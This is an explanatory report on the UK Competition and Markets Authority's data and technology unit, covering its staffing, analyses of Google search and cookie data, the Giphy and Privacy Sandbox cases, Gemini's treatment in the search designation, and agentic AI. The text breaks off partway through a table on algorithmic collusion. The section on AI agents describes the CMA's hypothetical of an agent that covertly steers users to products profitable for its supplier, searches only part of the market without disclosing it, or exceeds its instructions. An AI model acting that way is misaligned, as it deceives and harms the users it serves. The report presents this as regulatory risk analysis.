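# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's data and technology unit and its in-house AI expertise

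## What is the CMA's data and technology unit, and who runs it?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer regulator. It is a government department without a minister, answers to Parliament and employs about 1,000 people. It acts against cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, reviews mergers, enforces consumer protection law and studies whole markets that seem to work badly. Since 2025 it has also had powers to set rules for the largest digital firms. In February 2019 the CMA launched its Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit, a group of data scientists, engineers and other technical specialists who work on cases alongside the lawyers and economists. The economist Stefan Hunt founded the unit. The unit's work is now part of a larger directorate, Data, Technology and Insight (DTI), which Karen Croxson runs.

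Before the unit existed, the CMA's economists usually led on data analysis and on questions about how a technology worked. This became harder as the firms under investigation changed. *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (Hunt, 2022) describes a growing information gap between firms and agencies. A digital firm knows what data it holds and how its algorithms rank products, and it can test many versions of a web page to learn which one customers respond to. A regulator can compel the firm to hand over information, but someone has to know what to ask for and recognise a misleading answer. Hunt thought regulators mainly lacked knowledge of each firm's own systems, rather than technique. Many of his former colleagues in financial regulation had gone to big technology firms, and he judged that a regulator need not be far behind them in methods.

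Much of the public detail about how the unit works comes from that paper. Hunt wrote it while running the unit, and it gives his own views, not the CMA's, so his assessments of the unit's success deserve some caution, though his admissions of problems are probably more reliable.

### From ten planned posts to almost fifty

The CMA announced the team in November 2017. It said it already did a lot of work with data, and wanted to bring that work together under one senior leader and "match the increasing levels of expertise in companies" (The Register, *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team*, 2017). On 18 May 2018 it named Hunt to the post, with a planned team of around ten (CMA, 2018). The team was to work out how firms use data and algorithms, improve how the CMA obtains and uses data, and build links with technology businesses and researchers. Hunt came from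 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, where he had founded a similar unit for behavioural economics and data science.

The unit outgrew its planned ten staff, reaching 20 by October 2019, 35 by January 2021 and almost 50 by June 2022. Some of that growth was probably reorganisation, since the unit also took in digital forensics and document-handling skills that the CMA already had. It was still large compared with similar teams elsewhere. By Hunt's count, the French competition authority had started its digital unit with five people in January 2020, the Australian regulator's data analysis unit had 19, and the Dutch authority had around 20 data scientists. Hunt also quotes Bill Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission who had recently left the CMA's board. Kovacic ranked the arrival of such teams among the top five developments in competition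 work in three decades.

### Five roles

Hunt uses "technologist" as an umbrella word for agency staff with data and technology skills, and he sorts their work into five roles:

- **Expert advice.** A specialist joins or advises a case team, explains how the firm's technology works, helps to write the formal requests for information and reads what comes back.
- **Data acquisition and data science.** The unit asks firms for far larger datasets than the CMA could previously handle. It also assembles its own, for instance by web scraping, which means collecting data from websites automatically with software.
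- **Tool building.** Staff write software for the CMA's internal work, such as checking and searching the documents that merging firms submit. Hunt's reason for doing this in-house is that too few agencies want such products for a commercial market to supply them.
- **Behavioural science.** Specialists study how consumers respond to the design of a website, a subscription or a proposed remedy.
- **Research and horizon scanning.** The unit studies new technologies early, so that the CMA can prepare for them and find possible cases.

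Hunt had "no doubt" that expert advice achieved the most per person. One or two people who understand a technology can speed up a whole case team or change the direction of a case, without new infrastructure. In the CMA's study of digital advertising, one data engineer who already knew something about online tracking proposed a new line of investigation and then wrote the annex on it, which later case teams kept using. Hunt thought large-scale data analysis, scraping and behavioural work also had high total impact, but each took many more hours. Tools and data pipelines (automated steps that collect and clean data) take longest to produce benefits, and they need steady attention from colleagues with case deadlines. This ranking is Hunt's judgement from experience as a manager, which he supports with examples but not with measurements of hours against results.

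### Who works there

By 2022 the unit had four groups of specialists with skills that were new to the CMA, including data scientists, data engineers and behavioural specialists. Data scientists extract information from data using traditional statistics and machine learning. Hunt notes that they use a wider set of practical techniques than econometricians, the economists who specialise in statistics, though many econometricians have become data scientists. Data engineers build and maintain the underlying systems, and consider formats, security and whether a process will still run when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Both groups mostly write code, chiefly in Python. Behavioural specialists come from economics, psychology, statistics and sometimes anthropology.

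The fourth pool, technology insight, was not in the original design. Hunt had assumed that data scientists and engineers would want to join important cases about Google or Facebook and do whatever the case required. Most did not, because they had trained to write code and wanted to do that. Much of the technical work in a competition case is qualitative: reading a firm's internal documents, working out how a tracking system passes data along, and explaining the consequences to lawyers. This work still required a technical background, so handing it back to the lawyers and economists was a poor solution.

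The CMA created a separate team for people who understood technology and were interested in the cases. Some had been data scientists or engineers. Others had worked on technology policy in government or civil society, and a few were existing CMA staff with backgrounds in law or economics. The team usually joins a case before the rest of the unit, decides what help the case needs, and brings in data scientists or engineers for defined tasks. The team sits next to these specialists because they often know the technology more deeply.

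Alongside these four pools, the unit included digital forensics (recovering and examining material from devices) and eDiscovery (collecting and sorting electronic evidence). These two ran more like a service desk, with established demand from case teams. The unit also had an operations team of project managers. A former employee had advised Hunt that data scientists dislike managing projects and are bad at it, and that technology firms separate the two jobs.

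### How Hunt set it up

Hunt reported to the Chief Economist, and in 2022 he wrote that the arrangement had worked well for four years. It avoided the overhead of a new directorate. The economists were a much bigger group and already part of the case teams, so they could help a small new unit find cases where it would be useful. Either profession could do some of the tasks, which gave both a reason to share staff.

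Hunt organised the unit's teams by discipline rather than building mixed teams around functions such as intelligence or remedies. Data scientists work with other data scientists, and the unit assembles a mixed group when a project needs one. This helps the unit keep staff, because most technologists do not expect a career in competition policy and see themselves as members of their own profession.

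The same concern shaped how the unit dealt with cases. A specialist can either embed in a case, attending most of the key meetings, or advise from outside on a defined question. Embedding gives a much broader understanding of the case but takes a great deal of time. Hunt "typically" tried not to embed people unless a case would clearly benefit. The unit's criteria for choosing work included whether it would be interesting, to help retain staff.

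Recruitment was easier than he had expected. The CMA advertised many roles at once, so candidates were likely to find one that suited them, and it used coding tests wherever it could. It competed with technology firms' higher salaries by offering its mission of protecting consumers, which appealed most to people early in their careers, and access to data that nobody outside the firms could get without the CMA's legal powers to demand it. The CMA's undated advert *Lead Data Engineer* offers £63,800 to £71,550 a year for a senior post in the present directorate.

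The unit struggled to hire managers with technical knowledge, and technical experts who also liked qualitative work and could grasp competition law quickly. When it advertised for a director of algorithm assessment and technology insight, it received a very large number of enquiries but still found the right combination of skills scarce. This scarcity is awkward for the unit because technology insight staff provide much of the expert advice that Hunt valued most.

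### The limits in 2022

About 25 of the unit's staff worked on cases, compared with roughly 100 economists. The unit's staff took part in almost all of the CMA's digital cases, but they spent only a small amount of time on all but two or three. They were also new to competition and consumer law. Hunt concluded that the unit had limited capacity to influence a case early on, when the team decides what analysis to do. Hunt does not say so, but the preference for advising from outside probably made this worse, because a specialist who skips most meetings will miss some of those where the team plans its analysis.

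He was blunter about tool development. The unit planned its work in two-week "sprints", a practice borrowed from software firms, but he judged that the longer-term projects had "not been sufficiently agile". He thought they needed clearer and more demanding targets, and that developers needed to show colleagues rough versions earlier and more often.

Several related jobs fell outside the unit's remit. The CMA's Legal Service set the rules on how the organisation may use data, a job that belongs to the data unit at the Australian regulator. Others were responsible for intelligence and for policy, although technologists contributed to policy. The unit ran the systems behind its own tools but not the rest of the CMA's IT. It built its own platform for accessing cloud computing services because data scientists cannot work if every new software package needs to go through a slow approval process.

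### Croxson and the DTI directorate

Croxson joined in September 2023. She also came from the FCA, where she had been deputy chief economist and head of research, and had earlier led data science and AI work at the consultancy McKinsey. She was initially to report to the chief economic adviser, as Hunt had, according to Research Live's *FCA head of research joins the CMA*. On 2 April 2024 she became the CMA's first Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer. The CMA's *Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer* lists responsibilities that include the DaTA unit, programmes on AI, the analysis of emerging technologies, and the CMA's internal technology infrastructure. Most of the duties beyond the unit had been outside Hunt's remit.

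By April 2025 the CMA had turned the unit into an executive directorate, DTI. The CMA's *Driving business and investor insight across our work* (2025) lists the directorate's skills as strategic analysis, financial analysis, data science and engineering, AI and technology analysis, behavioural science, and digital forensics. DTI includes an AI Centre of Excellence, which develops AI expertise for the CMA's own use and to inform how it regulates. The strategic side marks a change of emphasis, as Hunt's paper describes no equivalent group. The CMA was recruiting from consulting firms, investment banks and venture capital for people who could explain how an AI company raises money and plans to make a profit.

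Croxson still leads DTI. The CMA's May 2026 structure chart shows two senior directors under her: Sholthana Begum for technology and digital, and Tory Frame for strategic insights, analytics and AI. DTI used to be part of the chief economic adviser's office and is now a separate unit alongside it.

DTI is also separate from the Digital Markets Unit (DMU), which the CMA set up in 2021 to prepare and run the special regime for the largest digital firms. Under that regime, the CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS), a legal finding that lets the CMA impose specific requirements on the firm's conduct. Will Hayter heads this work. DTI supplies technical expertise to it and to the rest of the agency.

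Spending is the best available guide to DTI's present size, because the staff tables in the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) list staff by grade, not by directorate. DTI spent £19.9 million in the year to March 2026, up from £18.3 million the year before. That is about 15% of the CMA's gross spending, and more than the £15.7 million spent on the chief economic adviser's office. A good part of DTI's budget probably pays for the agency's own computer systems, since the CMA's IT costs came to £5.8 million that year and only £38,000 of IT spending appears under corporate services. DTI's larger budget therefore doesn't show that technologists now outnumber economists on cases.

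DTI grew while the CMA as a whole shrank. After overspending, the agency began a voluntary redundancy programme in December 2024 aimed at around 100 posts, as City AM reported in *CMA begins redundancy programme after overshooting budget*. Total staff, in full-time equivalents, fell from 1,130 in March 2025 to 1,001 a year later, and 73 people left through the scheme during that year. The CMA accounts don't show whether any of them came from DTI, because they don't break down the exits by department. The accounts attribute DTI's higher spending mainly to staffing in support of the CMA's digital transformation programme, so at least some of the new capacity went into modernising the agency rather than casework. Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers*, reported that the DMU's staffing, by contrast, had dropped by 16% since the start of 2025.

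According to Wolters Kluwer's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*, the CMA intends to invest further in its in-house technology, data and AI staff in 2026–27, partly to look for unlawful conduct by pricing algorithms. The money will have to come from a budget that is flat in cash terms and therefore falls after inflation.

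## How do its specialists investigate a firm's data and algorithms?

In January 2021 the CMA published *Algorithms*, in which its DaTA unit set out how algorithms can harm customers and competitors, and how a regulator might detect the harm. The paper covers everything from simple pricing rules to machine learning. The CMA issued a call for evidence with it and used it to launch a programme of work on analysing algorithms.

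One theory of harm (an explanation of how a firm's conduct could damage competition or consumers) is self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. The standard example is the European Commission's Google Shopping case. Google's algorithms for pushing poor-quality sites down its search results demoted rival price-comparison sites, but Google exempted its own comparison service and displayed it prominently.

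Ranking can also harm customers directly. Showing expensive products first to people a shop expects to pay more has much the same effect as charging them higher prices, and customers can't see what others are shown. The unit found little evidence that online retailers personalised their listed prices, but it suspected that firms might use less visible methods instead.

The unit also worried about algorithms that remove too little harmful content. A platform may say its software deletes fake reviews or hate speech, but nobody outside the firm can check how much it misses. The consumer group Which? had found thousands of suspicious reviews on Amazon despite the company's filters. Where only buyers can post reviews, each fake one also brings the platform a sale, which weakens its incentive to search hard for them. The last concerns on the unit's main list are algorithmic discrimination and collusion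 between pricing algorithms.

### Testing from outside and from inside

Without the firm's help, investigators can vary what goes into a system and record what comes out. The CMA has used mystery shoppers to do this. Academics have built artificial users with different browsing histories and compared the adverts each received, and one group studied Uber's surge prices by imitating the requests its app sends. These methods can reveal a suspicious pattern but often can't explain it. A recommendation may depend on a person's past purchases, device or location, and an outsider doesn't know which of these the firm used. The system may also treat artificial users differently from real ones. Some outputs, such as the category to which a firm has assigned a customer, never appear on a screen.

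With access to the firm, the CMA would start with documents showing what the designers wanted, what they trained the algorithm to maximise, and how they measured success. Investigators would then examine the data going in and out. Running the code on test data generally works better than reading it, because the harm may come from the training data, and even the developers of a complex model may not know why it produces a given result. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission analysed 1.7 billion search queries and simulated swapping the positions of results to see how clicks changed.

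The unit thought the most effective test might be a randomised trial, in which the firm changes the system for some users and compares them with the rest. Large websites run many such trials for their own purposes, and a regulator can ask for the results.

All of this depends on the firm's cooperation or on legal powers. The CMA could already demand data, code and documents in a formal investigation. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets it require firms that have strategic market status (SMS), or are under investigation for it, to perform a specified demonstration or test and to vary their usual conduct towards some or all users. For example, the CMA might require a search engine to run its ranking with one signal removed and hand over the results. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK*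 (2026), the CMA could also gain the power to request demonstrations of algorithms, or changes to how firms display information, as part of its work on algorithmic pricing. That power would cover firms outside the SMS regime, which probably include most users of pricing software.

### One week of searches

The unit had already tried some of these methods in the CMA's study of digital advertising, which ran from July 2019 to July 2020. One question was whether Google's size gives it data that rivals can't match. Search engines learn from people's queries and the results they click. Every engine has plenty of data on common queries, so any advantage should lie in the rare ones.

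The CMA obtained records of every UK search on Google and Bing during one week in 2020: between 3 and 4 billion on Google, and between 100 and 200 million on Bing. Because searches can contain private details such as home addresses, the CMA received the text only in hashed form. A hash function turns each query into an unreadable code, and identical queries always produce the same code. Analysts could therefore count the matches between the two companies without reading anyone's searches. Hunt and the CMA's *Appendix I* report these overlaps:

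| Type of query | Share of Google's that Bing also received | Share of Bing's that Google also received |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of median frequency | about 25% | over 80% |
| Rare searches | about 1% | about 31% |
| All distinct queries | 2.1% | 33.5% |

Hunt puts Bing's share of Google's rare searches at 0.95% and Google's share of Bing's at over 30%. Dividing 30 by 0.95 gives about 32, which is the source of the claim that Google has "over 30 times better data" on rare queries. The ratio compares two chances of a match, so it doesn't mean that Google's results are 30 times better or that Google holds 30 times as many examples of each query.

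Much of the gap comes from size alone. In the bottom row, both percentages are based on the same number of shared queries, so they differ only because the totals do. Google received about 16 times as many distinct queries as Bing, so the shared queries are a 16 times larger percentage of Bing's total (33.5%) than of Google's (2.1%). That ratio would be the same whatever people had searched for. The ratio for rare searches also depends on other factors, but Google's size still widens the gap. A query that Bing received once is quite likely to appear among Google's billions, and the reverse is unlikely.

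The matching therefore measures Google's scale precisely, but the CMA needed other evidence to show that scale improves results. It relied on submissions from search companies and on a small academic literature, which found that extra data improves rankings but with rapidly diminishing returns. Google objected that a 2010 deal with Yahoo had doubled Bing's query volume without making Bing's results more relevant. It also said that major improvements, such as its BERT language model, hadn't depended on having more queries. The CMA replied that Bing was still far smaller than Google after the Yahoo deal, and that a large volume of searches may help a company test and refine new technology, wherever that technology comes from. This argument is reasonable for rare queries, though the hashed data can't show whether it is correct. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the CMA's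 approach, later challenged the assumption that data advantages prevent rivals from competing effectively.

Hunt says the analysis led the case team to consider making Google share its search data. *Appendix V* of the CMA's study assesses possible remedies. In March 2026 the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) cited that appendix when it complained that the CMA's proposed requirements for Google would do little to make critical data available to competitors.

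The week of search data also let the CMA compare advertising prices. *Opening the Black Box* (Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) reports that advertisers paid 30 to 40% more per click on Google than on Bing for the same queries. Because clicks on Google might be worth more, the analysts also compared the price paid with the advertiser's bid, as a guide to what the click was worth to the advertiser. Google captured a larger share of the bid than Bing did on both mobile and desktop. This check was imperfect because 40 to 50% of Google's UK search revenue came from automated bidding, where Google's algorithm sets the bid.

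The team also analysed a separate dataset of several billion records from Google's system for selling advertising space on other websites. Publishers suspected that Google was taking hidden fees. The team traced payments from advertiser to publisher and found no clear evidence of this. Google kept about 30%, in line with or slightly below estimates for the market.

### The cookie experiment

A third-party cookie is a small file that lets an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. The CMA wanted to know what these cookies were worth to publishers, the websites that sell advertising space. Google was already running a trial on this in the summer of 2019. The CMA asked it to preserve the UK data, and Google extended the trial into September. For a randomly chosen half of the users, Google's systems couldn't use the information attached to the cookie.

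Hunt reports the result both as a fall of about 70% in a publisher's revenue when cookies are blocked and as a rise of about 70% in the price of advertising when it is targeted. These aren't equivalent, because reversing a 70% fall takes a 233% rise. The CMA's *Appendix F*, which contains the full analysis, supports the first version. Its best estimate is that publishers' revenue per query (here, each time a user loads a page) falls by about 70% in the short run.

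A simple comparison showed a 42% fall in revenue per advert. The analysts then excluded users who already had no cookies, very high payments and some cases where the trial had put Google at a disadvantage. After they also adjusted for differences between users and websites, the estimated fall was 51%. It was 52% when they added up the revenue from all the adverts on a page.

For the last step, from 52% to 70%, the analysts assumed that page visits missing from Google's data had earned nothing. The data included a visit only if Google's systems had handled an advert on the page, and the group without cookies had fewer recorded visits. To make the two groups the same size, the analysts copied visits of the under-represented kinds from the other group, set their revenue to zero, and added them to the group without cookies.

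Some of those visits may have earned money through other advertising exchanges, which Google couldn't observe. The CMA therefore gave a range of 40 to 70%. It expected a much smaller effect if cookies disappeared everywhere, because advertisers would adapt, for instance by matching adverts to the content of the page. Advertisers had no reason to adapt during the trial, since billions of other users still had cookies. Hunt gives the 70% figure without these caveats.

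### From a theory of harm to a remedy

Technical work on a case can begin with the theory of harm. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had bought Giphy, a library of animated images that many rival apps used. The CMA suspected that Meta could use Giphy to collect data about those rivals, and one of the unit's data scientists spent much of the in-depth investigation working out whether this was technically possible. Some apps requested images from Giphy through a basic connection, while others built in Giphy software that could collect more detailed data. The team established from the technical details and Giphy's internal documents that Facebook might be able to add to its profiles of individual users, and to follow usage of rival apps in real time, though imprecisely.

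The CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy in November 2021. A tribunal found a procedural failing, so the CMA had to reconsider the case. The CMA reached the same result in October 2022, and Meta sold Giphy to Shutterstock in 2023. The decision also rested on Meta's ability to cut rivals off from Giphy's images and on the loss of Giphy as a possible competitor in advertising, so it is unclear from the outcome how much the data analysis counted.

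In the investigations into how Google and Amazon dealt with fake reviews, the unit's staff were full members of the case team and wrote substantial parts of the formal requests for information. They asked for large amounts of data and for details of the systems that detect fakes. In earlier work on the trading of fake reviews, they had met eBay and Facebook and assessed the technical reasons the firms gave for limiting their action. In January 2025, Google gave the CMA undertakings (formal promises) to improve its handling of fake reviews. Amazon did the same that June, about four years after the investigations opened. No court ruled in either case on whether the firm had broken the law.

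Sometimes a team discovers partway through a case that it needs different expertise. When the CMA investigated whether Meta used advertisers' data to benefit its own classified adverts and dating services, the unit first sent technology insight staff. It then added a data scientist with long experience of machine learning, including at technology firms, because the case depended on how Meta's algorithms used the data. Hunt says he enabled important lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed, but doesn't say what they were. The CMA ended the case in November 2023 by accepting commitments from Meta. Rivals that advertise on its platforms can now opt out of having their data used to improve Facebook Marketplace.

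Specialists can question a firm's engineers in meetings. The CMA says its staff read technical specifications and speak to the people who built a system. A firm may say that security or privacy requires it to restrict a rival's access to data, and the CMA has to judge whether that is true. Hunt says that staff have sometimes recognised during a meeting that a firm was being technically misleading, but he names no firms, so outsiders can't check this. He also argues that technical staff help firms, because they can recognise a good offer.

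Much of the Privacy Sandbox case was about designing a remedy. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and introduce new tools for targeting and measuring adverts. The CMA feared that publishers would lose revenue and that Google would strengthen its own advertising business. It opened an investigation in January 2021, before the change took effect. It worked on the case with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, as the two explained in a joint statement (CMA and ICO, 2021).

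Three of the unit's staff were working inside the case team by mid-2022. They had to judge details such as how advertisers would learn whether an advert had led to a purchase. Google proposed to combine many users' results, delay the reports and add random noise, so that advertisers would know someone had bought the product but not who. More noise protects users better but makes the reports less useful. Google also wanted to restrict the device information that companies can use to track people without cookies, but websites use some of the same information to prevent fraud.

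The CMA (2022) accepted Google's commitments that February. Google had to keep data separate between Chrome and its advertising business, and to observe a standstill period before removing third-party cookies while the CMA decided whether to reopen the case. Technologists and economists worked together on a testing programme, which the CMA's *Summary of testing of Google Privacy Sandbox proposals* describes. The tests had a similar weakness to the 2019 trial because they used a small sample of traffic while the technology was still changing. Google decided to keep the cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. The commitments had prevented Google from removing cookies on its own timetable, but many advertisers and publishers had also objected to the plan, so the CMA's share of the credit is unclear.

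### What could economists have done alone?

Hunt claims that technologists created important new lines of work and significantly influenced case teams. Nearly all the evidence comes from people inside the CMA. Thornton and colleagues were describing their own study, and the CMA published its account of technology insight work to attract recruits. Outside groups dispute or use the findings without addressing who produced them. The best documentary support is the CMA's *Appendix G*, which Hunt attributes to a data engineer. *Appendix G* discussed restrictions on third-party cookies and proposals to limit cross-site tracking months before the CMA opened the Privacy Sandbox case.

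Economists could probably have done the cookie analysis, since the dataset had only a few million rows and the main method was regression, a standard tool in economics. The team also used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of users who are affected differently. This gave an average fall of 72%, compared with 70% from the regression, and much the same pattern across users.

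The search and fee datasets, which contained billions of records, were harder to analyse. Hunt says the CMA couldn't have done the study's large-scale analysis without advanced data skills. Thornton and colleagues thought that free software and cheap cloud computing made such work feasible for a regulator, provided it had specialists in-house. They also note that earlier reviews in the UK and the US had reached similar broad conclusions about the large platforms without this data. The analysis added estimates of how large the problems were. For this, the CMA needed its legal power to demand the records as much as it needed staff who could process them.

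Hunt says an economist or lawyer could "absolutely" have understood the Privacy Sandbox technology, but he thinks a technical background made the work much faster and more thorough. The evidence supports this better than it supports the stronger claim that specialists changed the course of a case.

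## How does it support digital markets regulation and the analysis of AI?

The CMA opened the Privacy Sandbox case before Google had removed third-party cookies from Chrome. Hunt wanted the agency to get involved early more often, because it then has more options, and some of them cost less. For example, it can deal with a problem when a merger comes up for review instead of bringing a case against the merged firm years later, or it can work with an industry on technical standards. To find these opportunities, the DaTA unit's technology insight team and the Digital Markets Unit (DMU) ran a horizon-scanning process with four stages:

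1. The technology insight team keeps a watch list of new technologies and trends.
2. It researches the most important ones and writes "Technology Primers" on them.
3. The DMU discusses possible problems with people outside the CMA.
4. The DMU leads formal studies, which compete for a place among the CMA's other possible cases.

Each team helps with the stages that the other leads, because the work needs both technical knowledge and a sense of which competition or consumer problems the CMA could act on.

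By June 2022 the two teams had researched cloud computing, internet-connected home devices, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies use data while revealing less about individuals. Hunt connects the privacy research to the Privacy Sandbox case and to the idea of making Google share its search data, which would be hard to do safely without these technologies.

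### Foundation models

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many tasks. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says horizon scanning identified them in 2022 as "particularly striking", which gave the agency time to build expertise. Hunt's June 2022 list doesn't include them, so any detailed research probably began in the second half of that year. ChatGPT came out that November, so the head start may have been short.

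The CMA then reviewed the market and published reports in 2023 and 2024. It spoke to large and small companies that develop or use the models, and to investors, consumer groups and academics in the UK and abroad. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, described two of the concerns to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). One is whether developers can get the data, computing power and technical expertise they need. The other is that a large firm can use its strength at one level of the supply chain to shut out a challenger at another. A company that sells popular office software, for instance, could build in its own AI assistant and make rival assistants harder to use.

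The CMA responded with six principles for the industry: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Cardell (2024) argued in *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation and growth. A firm can ignore the principles without penalty unless its conduct also breaks competition or consumer law. The principles are therefore weakest on access to data and computing power, where refusing to supply a competitor is often legal.

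The unit's role in the review is less clear than its well-documented role in the scanning. Cardell credits the CMA's in-house capability in technology, data and AI without naming a team. Since then, the CMA has used the analysis mainly as background for other work. It applied the principles to AI agents in 2026, and Cardell used the two concerns to explain why the new regime for large digital firms mattered.

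### Is Gemini part of Google Search?

That regime came into force in January 2025. A designation of strategic market status (SMS) covers a particular digital activity, not the firm's whole business, so the CMA has to decide exactly which products belong to the activity. For AI products, this is partly a technical question. The CMA must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and a position of strategic significance, and it must consider likely developments over at least the next five years. Designation doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the CMA must consult again before it imposes any requirements.

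The unit had done related work in the CMA's earlier study of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. Both companies defended their restrictions as protection against cyberattacks. Hunt says the technology insight team examined what security problems might follow from opening up app distribution and web browsers, what could reduce them, and how hard the changes would be to implement.

The first investigation under the new regime to deal with AI assistants in detail concerned Google's search business, which handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK. When the CMA began the investigation in January 2025, it proposed to cover Google's Gemini assistant whenever Gemini used Google's search infrastructure, because Google had said publicly that Gemini "taps into" search results. *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains how the CMA's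 understanding changed.

Gemini uses search results to make its answers more accurate and to include links, a process called grounding. It turns the user's prompt into a query for Google Search, which finds and ranks pages from its index and returns the results. Gemini adds these to its other material and writes an answer. Google told the CMA that Gemini does this for only a minority of prompts, though the published decision leaves out the exact figure.

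CMA staff held a technical "teach-in" call with Google and tested the Gemini assistant on a phone and in a web browser. In one test, Gemini displayed a Google Search icon while it worked and gave links to websites. In another, pressing "More" under a table of results opened Google's ordinary results page. The CMA concluded that Gemini was at least a way of reaching Google Search. However, the Chrome browser and Google's smart speakers are also ways of reaching it, and the CMA hadn't treated those as search services. It decided that Gemini was acting as a "user" of Google Search, because Gemini combined the results with other inputs to produce something new.

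The CMA also looked at what people used AI assistants for. Prompts to all the main assistants totalled 5 to 10% of the number of Google Search queries, and Gemini's share was below 1%, excluding business users. In a survey, 5 to 9% of consumers used AI assistants frequently or most often for tasks such as finding a product or a particular website. Interviews suggested that existing users were coming to rely on assistants for search. The CMA treated the interviews cautiously because all the interviewees used AI and may have understood "search" differently.

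In October 2025 the CMA designated Google. The designation covered AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a tab in Google Search that gives longer answers. It did not cover Gemini. Google agreed that AI Overviews and AI Mode were part of search.

Critics on both sides objected to the CMA's treatment of AI. Google and a technology trade association described generative AI as a new field at an early stage, while news publishers, a group of academics and others thought the CMA was too cautious in leaving Gemini out. In *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute objected to treating Gemini as an ordinary user of search and pointed out that Google could easily change several features the CMA relied on, such as Gemini's separate branding.

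The CMA replied that it had weighed all the evidence together and that critics of the exclusion had offered nothing new. It promised to hold a public consultation before adding Gemini, though the law doesn't require one. Google wanted the CMA to reopen the question only if key facts changed, for example if Gemini became the leading assistant and shared its branding with Search. The CMA refused to limit itself to such conditions. It can stop Google from using its power in search to favour Gemini even while Gemini remains outside the designation.

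The "user" argument is the weaker part of the decision. AI Mode, like Gemini, produces AI-written answers using Google's search technology, so the technical difference is mostly in where users find each product and how often it relies on search. Gemini's low usage is a better reason for leaving it out, but the figures date from 2025 and could change quickly. Technical work corrected the CMA's initial understanding of how Gemini used search. The decision's discussion of Gemini doesn't name a team, but technology insight staff were probably involved, since they routinely question engineers about systems.

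After the designation, the CMA drafted requirements for Google and discussed each one with businesses and civil society groups in February 2026, according to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

The CMA is still investigating Microsoft's business software and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft SMS, and on 2 December it updated its *Proposed decision* (2026) with the responses it had received. More than a million UK businesses and public bodies use the products, according to Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026). Woollacott's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (2026) reports that the CMA is worried that Microsoft makes it too hard for them to switch. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review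 Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists AI features among the subjects for possible further work, along with cloud licensing, security software and how well rival products work with Microsoft's. Work on that last subject will probably need technical staff.

### AI agents for consumers

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal given in ordinary language. On 9 March 2026 the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers*, about what agents could mean for shoppers and households. At the time, businesses mostly used agents for limited jobs such as handling refunds, and people usually had to confirm a shopping agent's actions. The CMA thought agents that acted more independently could save people time and find them better deals, especially in markets where switching supplier is tedious. It also thought many agent projects might fail or shrink.

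The main risk in the paper is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and might steer its user towards products that earn its supplier more. This would be hard to notice because the steering would be personal to each user. It is close to the unit's older worry about personalised rankings, except that an agent may also complete the purchase. People who delegate a lot may get worse at spotting mistakes, and may find it hard to leave a supplier if they can't take the agent's memory of their preferences with them.

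The CMA illustrates the risks with an invented agent that manages someone's shopping and bills. The agent might search only some of the market without saying so, or switch its user to an unsuitable energy tariff. The CMA suggests safeguards such as asking for confirmation before risky actions, keeping records of what the agent did, and making clear who is liable if it exceeds its instructions. The paper's analysis is based on how agents are supposed to work and reports no tests of real ones, so it is better at identifying risks than at showing how common they are.

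The CMA published guidance for businesses on the same day. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the same consumer law applies whether a company uses people or AI to deal with customers. The advice, as summarised in Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, is to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, design it to respect their legal rights, check its performance and fix problems quickly. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, and Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that this power also covers misleading practices by AI agents.

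Agents also raise questions about privacy and payments, which other regulators handle. The CMA works on these with the data protection, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) at the end of March as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

The CMA's preparation became useful within months. On 24 November 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks earlier, and the two discussed whether the terms and conditions respected consumers' rights. The CMA (2026) said Meta then changed the terms to make them fairer. The four DRCF regulators had also written to ministers about personal agents on 16 November.

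The statement doesn't specify which terms Meta changed, so outsiders can't tell how much the CMA achieved. The CMA did not approve the product. It is still talking to Meta, plans to review how Muse works in practice, and has set up a form for people to report their experiences with agents. Reviewing the terms was mainly a job for lawyers, but DTI is most likely to be useful in the technical testing needed to find out whether the agent stays within the limits its users set.

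### Can pricing software collude?

Croxson, who runs DTI, co-wrote a post in March 2026 on how software could help competitors keep prices high. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) takes its four routes from the academics Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

| Route | What happens | Position in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cartel | Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Clearly illegal |
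| Shared hub | Rivals pass sensitive information through the same software or data company, which may also recommend prices | Can be illegal even without direct contact between rivals |
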